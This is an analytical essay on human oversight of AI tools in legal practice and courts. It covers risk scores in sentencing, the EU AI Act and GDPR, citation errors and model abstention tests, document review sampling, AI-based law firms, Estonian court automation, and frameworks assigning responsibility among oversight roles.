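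The evidence on risk scores does not support the prediction that judges will simply follow the tool. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia often departed from its recommendations, and did so more often over time. The claim that people are poor at spotting a machine's errors has more support, given the 90% of bail judges whose overrides made things worse. But in Dane County the judge using the tool did better than the tool alone, so the combination is not always the worst option. None of these studies shows that judges lose their skills, but such a loss might take years to appear.

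*Loomis* supports the point about testing. COMPAS, a secret formula that nobody had validated in Wisconsin, contributed to a man being denied probation, and the court allowed its use largely because a judge made the final decision. It is hard to imagine a court allowing COMPAS to pass sentence by itself on the same evidence.

The proposed remedy is to assign each task to either the software or the judge. Software would transcribe the hearing or anonymise the judgment by itself, once tests had shown that it could. The judge would find the facts and apply the law by herself. Where the two kinds of work can't be separated, lawmakers should choose openly between human and machine, even if that means banning the tool. Another proposal is to make institutions prove that human oversight works before they adopt a system.

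This works well at the two ends of the table but less well in the middle. A judge with a 300-page expert report and forty other cases will want a summary, and checking it by reading the whole report would save her no time. A ban might only lead to hidden use, as happened with Neals's intern. One compromise would let the judge use a summary to navigate the report but require her to read any passage she relies on.

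### What the EU's AI Act asks of judges

Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, describes a human in the loop as the EU's primary safeguard against the risks of automation, in both its data protection law and the AI Act. According to FRIS, a research database, the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act include systems meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law. The Annex also covers systems that help apply the law to the facts, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. Purely administrative uses, such as anonymising judgments, are not in the high-risk category, so its boundary falls roughly between the second and third degrees in the table.

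Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. COMPAS as Wisconsin used it would have had trouble meeting the interpretation requirement, since a judge can hardly interpret a score correctly without knowing what went into it.

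The institution that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements cover most of what a person needs before it is fair to hold her responsible, but they leave out time, unless "support" includes it.

A court might leave oversight of an AI system to the judges who use it. *Judges-in-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) considers judges' duties, skills, motivations and biases, and finds this task too big for them alone. It proposes another way of involving judges in oversight that would protect judicial values more reliably. The task does seem too big for judges alone, if only because a judge sees one case at a time. A tool that overrates the risk of poor defendants by 10% would look reasonable in almost every case a judge decided. Someone would have to compare hundreds of cases to notice the error, and a trial judge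 has neither the data nor the time to do that.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems in uses such as these from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, judges in the EU may be using tools that do not have to meet Article 14.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. An institution might hope to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software produces, but European data protection law already addresses decisions that only look human.

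The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it had used for the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that it merely supplied information that others used to make decisions.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe the woman an explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency could say it had decided nothing. Northpointe and the Wisconsin courts were in much the same position with Loomis as the agency and the lender were with her.

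The SCHUFA approach could carry over to criminal sentencing, although the GDPR does not govern sentencing and a judge, unlike a lender, has to hear both sides and give reasons. A separate EU directive covers sentencing and has a similar rule. In *Loomis*, the court asked whether the judge had other reasons for his sentence, and a judge can nearly always find some. Under the SCHUFA test, the question is instead how strongly the decision depends on the score.

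Germany's constitution reserves judicial power for judges, and the University of Münster is studying how transparent a prediction about an offender must be for a judge who uses it to still decide for herself. Transparency would give her some of the information that the judge in *Loomis* lacked. Courts could also count how often each judge departs from the scores. A judge who follows them in 99 cases out of 100 may just be using a good tool, but she should be able to explain what was different about the case in which she didn't.

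## Legal tools that work without review of each output

Some legal tools save work because nobody checks every output. At Level 3, a human handles the problems that the tool flags, while at Level 4, the tool and the organisation that runs it must handle failures. A legal tool can combine the two levels by flagging some cases for a human and completing the rest without human review.

### Flagged and unflagged errors

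A flagged error is one the tool reports in time for someone to fix. In the motion about the leaking roof, the software might warn that it cannot find citation 14 in any database. An unflagged error looks like normal output. The software might cite a real decision for a point the court never decided, and give no warning.

A firm can rely on a lawyer using a Level 3 tool to deal with flagged errors. She has no reason to look for others, because the firm has told her to wait for flags. The number of unflagged errors therefore matters more than the tool's accuracy. If a tool gets 100 of 1,000 citations wrong but flags 95 of the errors, five reach the court. A tool that gets only 20 wrong but flags none lets all 20 through.

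False alarms are also a problem. If the error-prone tool also flags 400 good citations, the lawyer has 495 to look up and may start dismissing flags without reading them.

Software can catch an invented case by looking it up. Detecting that a real case does not support the argument is much harder, and this error is common. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, counts 933 court matters with this error among the 2,203 in Charlotin's database in October 2026.

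### Can language models tell when they have no answer?

Demir tested whether models decline to answer when the right legal authority is missing. American judges often follow a citation with a short summary of the cited case's holding, which is what the court decided. Demir took 5,314 passages from court opinions, each with the holding removed, and asked models to pick the missing holding from five choices. For 1,670 passages, a similar holding from another case replaced the right one among the choices, so the correct answer was a sixth option, "none of these".

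Six of the models were ordinary generative models. The other four were "decision models", a type that appeared in September 2026 and gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Picked "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
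| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Jev was the most cautious model and still chose a wrong holding in nearly a third of the cases where it should have chosen none. It also rejected about a quarter of the good holdings, and each of those rejections would have interrupted a lawyer unnecessarily.

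These are mostly cheap, fast models, and Demir ran the generative ones at low reasoning settings, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. But more reasoning does not guarantee better results. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers twenty datasets from many fields, found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining to answer. One explanation Demir cites is that most tests give credit for a lucky guess but none for admitting ignorance, so developers end up training models to guess.

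Models have also struggled with statutes. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested models on questions with some of the necessary material left out, so the correct response was to say that something was missing. GPT-4o did so in 72% of cases and HyperClovaX-14B in 43%. Both models are now old, but the gap between them suggests that a firm has to test the particular model it plans to use.

A second model can check the first. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider gave the same one, and sent disagreements to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, while unnecessary referrals rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. On those figures, the second model is worth using if a wrong citation does at least 1.1 times as much harm as an unnecessary referral, and for a lawyer facing a fine it does far more.

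When a wrong citation counted ten times as much as an unnecessary check, the best arrangement for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less. A firm can therefore make a Level 3 tool safer, but its lawyers still do much of the checking that Level 3 was supposed to remove.

Problems are harder to flag in everyday legal work than these tests suggest. The tests listed "none of these" as an option, but nothing prompts a drafting tool to check whether it left out a promise in the client's emails. However, the right authority was missing from 31% of Demir's passages, probably more often than in ordinary research, so the 9.4% is not an estimate of the share of wrong citations in a real brief.

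### A firm that passes hard cases to people

LawFairy, an immigration law firm in England, uses written rules to decide when to involve a human. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which covers England and Wales, authorised the firm in February 2026. According to Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, the firm's software encodes the law as decision pathways and does not use generative AI. LawFairy told Artificial Lawyer that it operates "without traditional lawyers delivering the outcomes".

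Many immigration questions, such as whether an applicant meets an income threshold, have objective answers. Others need judgement, such as whether the applicant is telling the truth or whether a refusal would interfere too much with family life. LawFairy's head of commercial says that the software organises the evidence in these cases and flags them for human input (quoted in Thomas, 2026, *Future of law*). That makes it a Level 3 tool for cases that need judgement and close to Level 4 for the rest.

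Fixed rules make the flags predictable, since the software will flag every case that its rules classify as requiring judgement. But it can miss a case that only looks routine. Suppose an applicant spent too many days abroad because her mother was dying, and the law allows officials to excuse such absences. If the form records only the number of days, the software will classify her as ineligible without flagging her case. Sönke Lund, who chairs an AI working group at the International Bar Association, warned Thomas about this kind of missed exception. He also doubts that complaints procedures are ready for cases in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement.

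### Who answers for an unflagged error

Suppose a drafting tool cites a real decision for a point it doesn't support and raises no flag. The firm has told its lawyers to check only flagged citations, so the lawyer signs the motion without checking this one, and the client loses.

Responsibility is spread among the developer, the firm and the lawyer. The developer set the confidence threshold below which the software flags a citation, and it probably knows how often the flagging fails, but it never saw this case. The firm could have tested the tool on old motions before telling its lawyers to trust it. The lawyer had a duty to the court and could have refused to sign, but nothing alerted her to this citation.

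Professional rules hold the lawyer responsible. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau notes that solicitors cannot defend a mistake by blaming the shortcomings of an AI system. The client at least knows whom to pursue, even if the lawyer was only following their firm's instructions.

English law can also apply to the firm's decision to rely on flags. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes English law for new technology, published a legal statement on AI harms. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, calls it substantial and authoritative. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*, professionals may be liable if they fail to test an AI system or to validate its outputs effectively. They may also be liable for not using AI. The statement's example is an auditor who could have used AI to check more transactions for fraud than people could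 review.

The developer is harder to hold liable. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) points out that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer could not have predicted how the system would go wrong. The claimant also has to show what caused the loss, which is difficult if the software is opaque or nobody kept records. English judges sometimes treat a claimant's evidence generously when the defendant is to blame for gaps in it. That might help a client whose law firm kept no logs, but it would not explain why the software missed the error.

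### Document review without reading every document

Lawyers have used technology-assisted review for more than a decade without supervising it document by document. The tool predicts which documents matter in discovery, the process in US litigation that requires each side to search its own records and hand over the documents the other side is entitled to see, so lawyers have less to read. *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) puts discovery at between a third and a half of all litigation costs in the cases that use it.

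A typical review goes like this:

1. Lawyers who know the case read a set of documents and label each one relevant or not relevant.
2. The software learns which words and other features go with each label, and ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant.
3. Lawyers read from the top of the ranking. In many systems their decisions retrain the software, which then ranks the rest again.
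4. When few relevant documents are still turning up, the lawyers stop and propose to leave out the rest.
5. They read a random sample of the documents left out, to estimate how many relevant ones they missed.

The lawyers supervise the software closely while they train it and usually read the documents they hand over, partly to hold back confidential legal advice. But nobody reads most of the documents left out, and the software does not flag doubtful ones. For those documents, the review is close to Level 4, and the sample is the main protection.

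#### What the sample can show

Suppose a company hands over 8,000 relevant documents and leaves out 90,000. Its lawyers read a random 2,000 of the 90,000 and find 10 relevant ones, or 0.5%. If the same rate holds for all 90,000, the company has missed about 450 relevant documents. Its *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that it found, is then 8,000 out of about 8,450, or about 95%.

The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only ten documents. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed is about 220 to 830, which puts recall between roughly 91% and 97%.

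A low error rate among the documents left out does not guarantee good recall. If the company had handed over only 100 relevant documents and found the same 0.5% error rate in its sample, it would have missed about 450. Recall would be 100 out of 550, or about 18%. Anyone judging the review needs to know how many relevant documents the company found and how many it missed.

The sample also counts every document equally, even though one of the 450 could be the email that would have decided the case. If the lawyers misunderstand what is relevant, they will make the same mistake in the training labels and in the sample, so the estimate will look better than it should.

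#### What the courts have accepted

The leading American ruling is *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), an employment discrimination case involving about three million emails. Judge Andrew Peck approved computer-assisted review for suitable cases. The defendants planned to check 2,399 randomly chosen documents that the software had ranked as irrelevant. They also agreed to show the plaintiffs the documents used to train the software, except for confidential legal advice.

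In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Judge Peck wrote that American courts now let a party use technology-assisted review if it wants to. He also warned against holding the method to a higher standard than keyword searches or human review, which miss documents too. A year later, in *Hyles v. New York City*, he refused to force a party to use it. The English High Court approved the method in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016), where both sides had agreed to it.

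A lawyer must still sign a discovery response under Rule 26(g) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By signing, the lawyer certifies that the response follows the rules, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. If the certification breaks the rule without good reason, the court must sanction the signer, the client or both. In England, the client normally signs a statement describing the search. Neither signer has to certify that somebody read every document.

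This promise is fairer than a promise that every citation is correct, because the signer can find out whether it is true. She can ask how the lawyers trained the software, how large the sample was and what it contained. If she signs without asking, she is clearly responsible for a poor review. But she has not broken her promise if she did everything properly and the software still missed a decisive email.

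This arrangement is harder to trust when the parties are adversaries. Curl and colleagues point out that the party searching the records is in effect working for its opponent and would rather not find anything that hurts its own case. It could stop the review early or label borderline documents as irrelevant. The opponent cannot see what was left out, so it needs to know how the sample was designed and what the results were.

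Cheaper review may not reduce the total cost either. American judges limit discovery to what is proportionate to the case, and Curl and colleagues expect that judges may allow the parties to demand more documents if each one costs less to review.

#### Generative AI for the same task

A generative model needs no labelled training set. Lawyers describe in words what counts as relevant, and the model applies the description to each document. The sample works the same way, because it measures what the review left out, regardless of how the documents were sorted. Lawyers would need to draw a new sample whenever they change the description or the model, since either change could affect thousands of documents.

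New Law Journal's *Justice at the algorithm's edge* (2026) reports that English courts have warned that generative tools "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research". That warning carries less weight for a generative model that sorts existing documents, because it may misfile an email but does not have to supply a case from memory. The rulings from 2012 to 2016 predate this kind of review, so a party that relies on them has to argue by analogy. A good sample would help that party, as would Judge Peck's warning against a higher standard.

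### Garfield, a law firm built on AI

In spring 2025, Garfield.Law became the first AI-based firm that the SRA authorised. It helps businesses in England and Wales recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* gives its launch prices as £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a letter threatening court action.

A user uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether the claim is too old and whether the debtor appears solvent, then drafts a letter. If the debtor does not pay, Garfield can prepare the claim and send it to the court electronically. It can also request judgment if the debtor does not respond, answer a defence and prepare the papers for trial.

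Garfield's narrow domain is a large part of what keeps it safe. Small debt claims depend mostly on facts and procedure, and the SRA says that the system cannot propose case law, so it has little opportunity to invent a precedent. In the American Arbitration Association's August 2025 interview, *Garfield Law*, the founders explain that fixed rules control what the language models can do. For example, ordinary code, rather than a language model, enforces the £10,000 limit. The developers also have the system simulate a user with a debt to see where it goes wrong.

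Garfield's clients have to approve every step. Daniel Long, one of its founders, said "we don’t let them take their hands off the wheel". Their approval is a sensible check on the facts, since a plumber, for example, knows whether he finished the job, but it is a poor check on the law because people who need Garfield are less likely to spot a legal mistake.

Lawyers provide the other check. At launch, co-founder Philip Young, a solicitor, was monitoring every document Garfield generated and planned to move to checking a sample based on risk. In April 2026 he told Thomas that a lawyer still checked documents made with language models before they went out. By that account, Garfield operated at Level 2 for those documents, despite its reputation as a firm without lawyers.

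Young also said that lawyers rarely changed anything, and that a human in the loop might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". As with the AI arbitrator, a low rate of changes could reflect good drafts or lax review. Planting a few mistakes in the drafts would help to show which.

Sampling would let Garfield grow, but it could miss mistakes. If Young read 60 randomly chosen documents and found no mistakes, up to about 5% of the others could still be wrong. He would need to read about 300 without finding a mistake to bring that figure down to 1%.

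#### Its first trial

In May 2026, Garfield's client Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, won about £7,000 in unpaid fees at Wandsworth County Court. Garfield had drafted the claim, the reply to a counterclaim and four witness statements, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. A human barrister, Dominic Li, argued the case at a three-hour hearing. He said the case depended on an oral agreement.

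Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, reports that no lawyer oversaw the work before trial, which conflicts with what Young told Thomas a month before the hearing. Young is the better source on how his own firm works, but he was describing its general practice, not this case.

By then, clients had started more than 600 claims and Garfield had recovered £500,000, the firm told the Law Gazette. These figures show that people use the service, but they are not enough to judge its accuracy because they do not include how many claims failed or how often lawyers corrected a document.

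The SRA holds named solicitors responsible for all of the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and it requires the firm to carry insurance. Young, who is also the firm's compliance officer, helped to design the system and can change or stop it, so he has much more power over errors than a junior lawyer who signs a brief produced by software that someone else bought. His position resembles that of the company responsible for a self-driving car under UK law. As the firm grows, he will know less about each claim, but he can still know how often the system fails.

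### Who is allowed to provide legal help

An accurate tool may still be illegal to offer. In the United States, state laws forbid people without a law licence from applying legal knowledge to someone's particular circumstances, and doing so is a felony in some states. A company can safely sell a blank form, but it risks breaking these laws if its software recommends a particular defence to a customer.

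Curl and colleagues describe Upsolve, a non-profit that trained volunteers to help people answer debt collection lawsuits. New York has a tick-box form for this, but one box asks about "laches", a defence based on unreasonable delay. A federal judge protected Upsolve's volunteers on free speech grounds, but an appeals court cancelled that protection because the judge had applied the wrong legal test. LegalZoom, which automates legal documents, has faced lawsuits over unauthorised practice of law in several states since 2011 and changed its business model after one of them.

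It remains unclear how these laws apply to AI. Some scholars argue that software is not a person and so cannot practise law, or that it only provides information, as a printed guide does. Bridget McCormack of the American Arbitration Association said in the Garfield interview that she knew of no US jurisdiction ready to approve such a service. Thomas notes that Utah and Arizona have been opening the market to new kinds of legal provider.

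The usual solution is to put a lawyer's name on the work, which gives the client someone to hold responsible, but the lawyer has to be paid. More than 70% of people sued over debts lose because they never respond, according to Curl and colleagues, even though many of the claims have no merit. Without an imperfect tool, people in that position would often get no help at all.

#### The *Mazur* litigation

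England restricts fewer activities. Anyone may give general legal advice, but only authorised people may conduct litigation, which includes starting a court claim, so Garfield needed the SRA's approval. The *Mazur* case concerned how much of this work an authorised lawyer can delegate.

The case began with a law firm's claim for unpaid fees against Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026) explains that Peter Middleton, who signed the details of the claim, had no practising certificate. In 2025 the High Court held that an unauthorised person could help a solicitor conduct litigation but could not conduct it, even under supervision. The ruling unsettled firms that relied on unauthorised staff.

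The Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 31 March 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal confirms unauthorised individuals can lawfully perform tasks* explains that an unauthorised person may carry out litigation tasks on behalf of an authorised one, provided the authorised person keeps responsibility for them. The authorised person is then legally the one conducting the litigation. Delegation also requires proper direction, management, supervision and control.

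Formal responsibility is therefore not enough. LexisNexis (2026) highlights a warning from Lady Justice Andrews, one of the three judges, that an unauthorised person who is really running the case for themselves commits an offence. The court also did not settle the definition of "conduct of litigation". According to gexall (2026) on the blog Civil Litigation Brief, litigators were still dealing with the consequences in July, when the Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators, published a report on them.

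*Mazur* concerned people and did not decide what a solicitor may delegate to software. By analogy, a solicitor could let software prepare and issue claims if she directs and supervises it properly. The hard question is whether reading a sample of the claims counts as proper supervision. A solicitor can question a paralegal about an odd decision and expect him to remember the correction. To do the same with software, she would need logs and the power to change the system. Young has both, but a solicitor who lends her name to a vendor's product may have neither.

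### Automated first decisions and the Estonian robot judge

Some proposals would let software decide small claims, with a right of appeal to a human judge. Estonia is the supposed model. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) opens with an Estonian project to have AI decide contract disputes of up to €7,000. Crootof's source was an article in *Wired*, and many others have repeated the story.

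Estonia had no such project. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the Wired article misleading and said that nobody in the country's public sector had even had that ambition. The ministry planned instead to automate payment orders, a simple procedure for undisputed debts that accounted for about half of civil cases.

That plan has made some progress. IDEAL, a source on the digital enforcement of judgments in Europe, states that the payment order system can issue orders automatically once it has verified the legal conditions. The software does not weigh evidence or choose between two accounts of a contract. According to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, Estonian courts in March 2026 used AI mainly for tasks such as transcription and translation, though its use to support decisions was growing. *Towards fully digital courts with AI*,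 a set of slides by a court adviser, Lauri, lists first drafts of judgments as a next step.

Estonia's expedited payment order procedure lets a lender claim up to €8,000 if the debtor raises no substantial objection. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that judges found the procedure unsuitable for consumer credit because many lenders were not lending responsibly. A judge would examine the evidence in an ordinary case, but under the expedited procedure the court had no sign of a problem unless the debtor objected.

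An appeal to a human has the same weakness, because the losing party has to start it. Suppose software decides 1,000 small claims and gets 50 wrong. If the losing parties appeal only 10 of those 50 decisions and the judge corrects all 10, the other 40 still stand. People with the least time, money or confidence are probably the least likely to appeal, so the number of appeals would not reveal whether the software made more mistakes in their cases.

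On appeal, the judge would also have to hear the case afresh, without giving weight to the automated decision, because an ordinary appeal rarely reopens the facts.

Crootof's deeper objection is that software keeps applying the version of a rule that someone encoded, while human judges adjust rules to unusual facts and changing social values. She calls the result technological-legal lock-in. Appeals could correct this only if enough unusual cases reach a judge. She accepts that human judges are slow, expensive and inconsistent, and that software might make a first assessment of whether someone broke a contract.

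The proposal is strongest for claims with clear rules and complete documents, such as fixed compensation for a delayed flight. It is weaker for a case like Taquidir's, which depended on what two people had said to each other. For any claim, a court could use the safeguard from document review and have judges rehear a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed. The court would then learn how often the software is wrong when nobody appeals, and could reopen similar cases.

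## Which oversight roles leave responsibility clear

A lawyer who reads every document a tool produces and a lawyer who reads one in twenty both provide human oversight, but they can prevent very different errors. Seven roles cover most of the arrangements in legal work, whatever the level of the software:

- The *author* writes the document and uses the software's suggestions.
- The *checker* reads every output in full, compares it with the sources and corrects it.
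- The *signer* sees a finished document and can only say yes or no.
- The *fallback* does other work until the software asks for help, and then takes over.
- The *sampling auditor* reads a random share of the outputs to estimate how often they are wrong.
- The *appeal reviewer* looks at a case only if somebody complains.
- The *institution* is the firm, court or public body that approves the tool for certain tasks, monitors it and can withdraw it.

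One person can have several roles. Philip Young at Garfield checks documents and also helps to decide whether the system keeps running.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *Power to intervene*: she can do something that averts the harm.
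- *Understanding*: she knows enough to recognise the risk and choose the right action.
- *Self-control*: she can decide what to do and carry it out, which includes staying attentive.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk.

An overseer is morally responsible if she has power, understanding and self-control, and she is effective if she also has fitting intentions. A lawyer who could easily have checked a citation but didn't care is responsible for the error, although she was useless as a safeguard. A junior lawyer with ten minutes and no database lacks the necessary understanding, even if she cares a great deal. Sterz and colleagues warn against equating moral responsibility with legal responsibility, which varies between countries and areas of law.

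Clear responsibility also requires a duty. A colleague might know that a citation is false without being responsible for catching it, if that is not his job. The paper treats time pressure as something that weakens understanding and, in extreme cases, power, rather than as one of the four conditions.

Sterz and colleagues define the condition of understanding as having sufficient knowledge of the situation. It makes more sense to ask what a lawyer could readily have found out, because the definition, taken literally, would excuse one who never opened the database and so did not know the citation was false.

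#### The seven roles against the four conditions

The author does well on all four. She has to read a decision to write about it, and working on the text keeps her attentive. She is weakest on understanding, because she may not know what the search tool left out.

The checker can meet all four conditions, but her self-control and intentions weaken over time. Sterz and colleagues describe "learned carelessness", which sets in when a reliable system produces no bad consequences for a while. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, distinguishes ceremonial sign-off from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. It reports repeated warnings in the literature that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or the text is fluent. Fluency is a particular problem in law because a language model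 writes bad arguments as fluently as good ones.

A firm can make the checker's job easier by training her on drafts with known errors. If she has to write a report each time she overrules the software, she may take more care, or she may stop overruling it.

The signer has more power than she seems to, because she can refuse to sign. Sterz and colleagues distinguish a fake option, such as a broken stop button, from a real option that is merely unattractive. Refusing is a real option, and it prevents all the harm unless a deadline is close. But she doesn't understand enough to know when to refuse.

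*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a signer who reviews three hundred proposals a day, or one every 96 seconds in an eight-hour day. The book treats her approvals as evidence that the oversight design has failed, and calls her a moral crumple zone. It adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an AI agent and the agent's reviewer.

The person acting as fallback can understand and control only what the software sends her. Sterz and colleagues describe a promising version of this role. The software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It goes ahead if the set has only one answer, and otherwise a person chooses among them. On some tasks, this makes the person and software together more accurate. But if the chosen probability is 95%, up to one set in twenty lacks the right answer, and the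 person choosing has no sign of which sets those are.

An auditor who reviews a sample of cases understands the pattern of errors better than anyone who sees one case at a time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this systemic oversight, as distinct from real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. The auditor can't correct most individual filings. To prevent further errors, she needs the authority to have the tool changed or switched off.

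The appeal reviewer may have full power over the cases that reach her and understand them fully, but have no power over the other cases and no understanding of them. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) proposes that humans take this role for AI more generally, entering the loop only on appeal.

The institution has the most power and can know the error rate if it chooses to measure it, but its weak point is its intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must pick the best candidates and also watch the software for unfairness. A managing partner who profits from faster filings and also decides how much checking they need has a similar conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though more satisfying work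 could make good intentions more likely. Naming the partner also helps, because only a person can pay attention or have intentions.

### Roles, levels and responsibility

The table combines these roles with the driving levels.

| Role | Nearest level | Responsibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 1 | Clear | She reads the sources and controls the text |
| Checker with enough time and the sources | 2 | Clear, except for some omissions | She can find the error and correct it |
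| Checker without them | 2 | Misplaced | She has the duty but cannot carry it out |
| Signer | 2 on paper | Misplaced | She can refuse to sign but has little basis for deciding when |
| Fallback, flagged error | 3 | Clear if the flag comes in time | She knows about the problem and can fix it |
| Fallback, unflagged error | 3 | Diffuse, or misplaced if only she is punished | The vendor set the flags, the firm relied on them and she was told to wait |
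| Sampling auditor | 4, or added to any level | Clear for the estimate, not for each output | She never sees most outputs |
| Appeal reviewer | 4 | Clear for cases appealed, diffuse for the rest | Errors that nobody reports never reach her |
| Institution | Any, and the main human role at 4 | Clear if a named person approves the tool, sees the error data and can stop it; otherwise diffuse | Committees and vendors can each point to the other |

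At Level 2, responsibility is clear if the lawyer checking the AI's work has the time and sources to do it, and misplaced if not. A firm could therefore change who is fairly to blame by changing the lawyer's deadline, even if the software stays the same.

### How much the human can change

Chiodo and colleagues describe three types of human oversight: trivial monitoring, endpoint action and involved interaction. The types differ in how much the result depends on the human, which they illustrate with a route planner. If the planner shows a driver one route, which she can take or ignore, she is doing trivial monitoring. If she chooses between the fastest, the most reliable and the most fuel-efficient route, she is taking an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, she tells the planner that she wants to visit her sibling, and it asks when she is travelling and what she has to bring. It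 might then suggest taking the train, or going on a day closer to the sibling's birthday.

The formal version comes from computability theory, the study of what machines can calculate. An *oracle machine* follows fixed steps but can pause, write down a question *w* and receive an answer *f(w)* from outside. Here the human supplies the answers. The machine starts with material *x*, such as a case file.

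- In trivial monitoring, the machine computes a result *g(x)* that does not depend on the human's answers at all. Mathematicians call *g* a total function, because it gives a result for every *x*. The human can only stop the machine before it delivers that result.
- In an endpoint action, the machine turns the file into a single question, *h(x)*, and the human's answer is the output, *f(h(x))*. This is a *many-one reduction*: the machine has reduced its problem to one question for the human.
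- In an involved interaction, the machine asks *w₁*, uses the answer *f(w₁)* to choose *w₂*, and continues with no limit fixed in advance. This is a *Turing reduction* that is not also a many-one reduction.

Every many-one reduction is also a Turing reduction, but not vice versa. Software that can question a human repeatedly can therefore solve at least as many problems as software that asks the same human one final question, and often more. A lawyer who chooses between three finished briefs must be able to judge whole briefs. If the software consults her while drafting, she can help by answering smaller questions, such as whether the builder ever promised repairs.

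The formal types do not measure how hard the human's job is. Twenty yes-or-no questions, fixed in advance, are mathematically almost the same as one choice from a list of about a million (2²⁰) options. A person can answer the questions but could not realistically read the list. Chiodo and colleagues point this out themselves, and add that a designer could fill a process with trivial questions such as "What is 1+1?".

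The types also do not depend on what the human actually does. Chiodo and colleagues classify the lender in the SCHUFA case as doing trivial monitoring because the person involved looked only at the credit score. But if that person was free to grant the loan, their decision could have changed the result, which makes it an endpoint action by the paper's own definition. The formal test can identify roles that are empty by design, but finding those that have become empty in practice requires records of what people did.

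#### Five places where oversight fails

Chiodo and colleagues sort the failures of human oversight into five categories. Each could explain why the motion about the leaking roof reaches the court with its false citation 14:

1. *The AI components*: the software invents the citation.
2. *The process and workflow*: the firm allows ten minutes for the review.
3. *The human-machine interface*: the warning appears in a panel that the lawyer never opens.
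4. *The human component*: she is tired, or trusts the software too much.
5. *Outside circumstances*: a court rule or social pressure makes proper checking impractical.

Several problems usually occur together. When Notre-Dame caught fire in 2019, the alarm system sent the monitoring office a message that did not specify where the fire was. The employee on duty was on his third day and working unsupervised. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then called his manager, who did not answer. Fire alarms in France never notify the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts, and more than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the brigade.

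The categories show where a failure happened, which may not be where it could have been prevented. Fatigue, for example, counts as a human failure even though the employer sets the hours. Assigning responsibility requires asking who could have changed each cause. At Notre-Dame, that points much more to whoever designed the alarm message and the training than to the guard on the stairs.

#### Does explaining the system make blame harder to assign?

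Chiodo and colleagues claim there is an "unavoidable trade-off" between explainability and responsibility. In an involved interaction, the human can understand and steer the software better. But each answer changes the next question, and each question changes how the human thinks, so it is hard to tell whose contribution caused an error. After an endpoint action, one can point to the person who made the final choice.

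The argument equates predicting a computation with explaining it afterwards. Nobody can predict a long negotiation, but a transcript can show how the parties reached their deal. An oracle machine is deterministic, so anyone with a log of the human's answers could replay the run. Language models often choose words partly at random, so a firm would have to save the models' outputs too.

Even with a log, we cannot tell what would have happened if the lawyer had given a different third answer, because her later answers might also have changed. If an argument gradually changed over forty exchanges into a theory that does not fit the facts, there may be no single exchange to blame. That part of the claim is still true, but it matters little for citation 14, because the lawyer could look it up before filing, no matter who introduced it.

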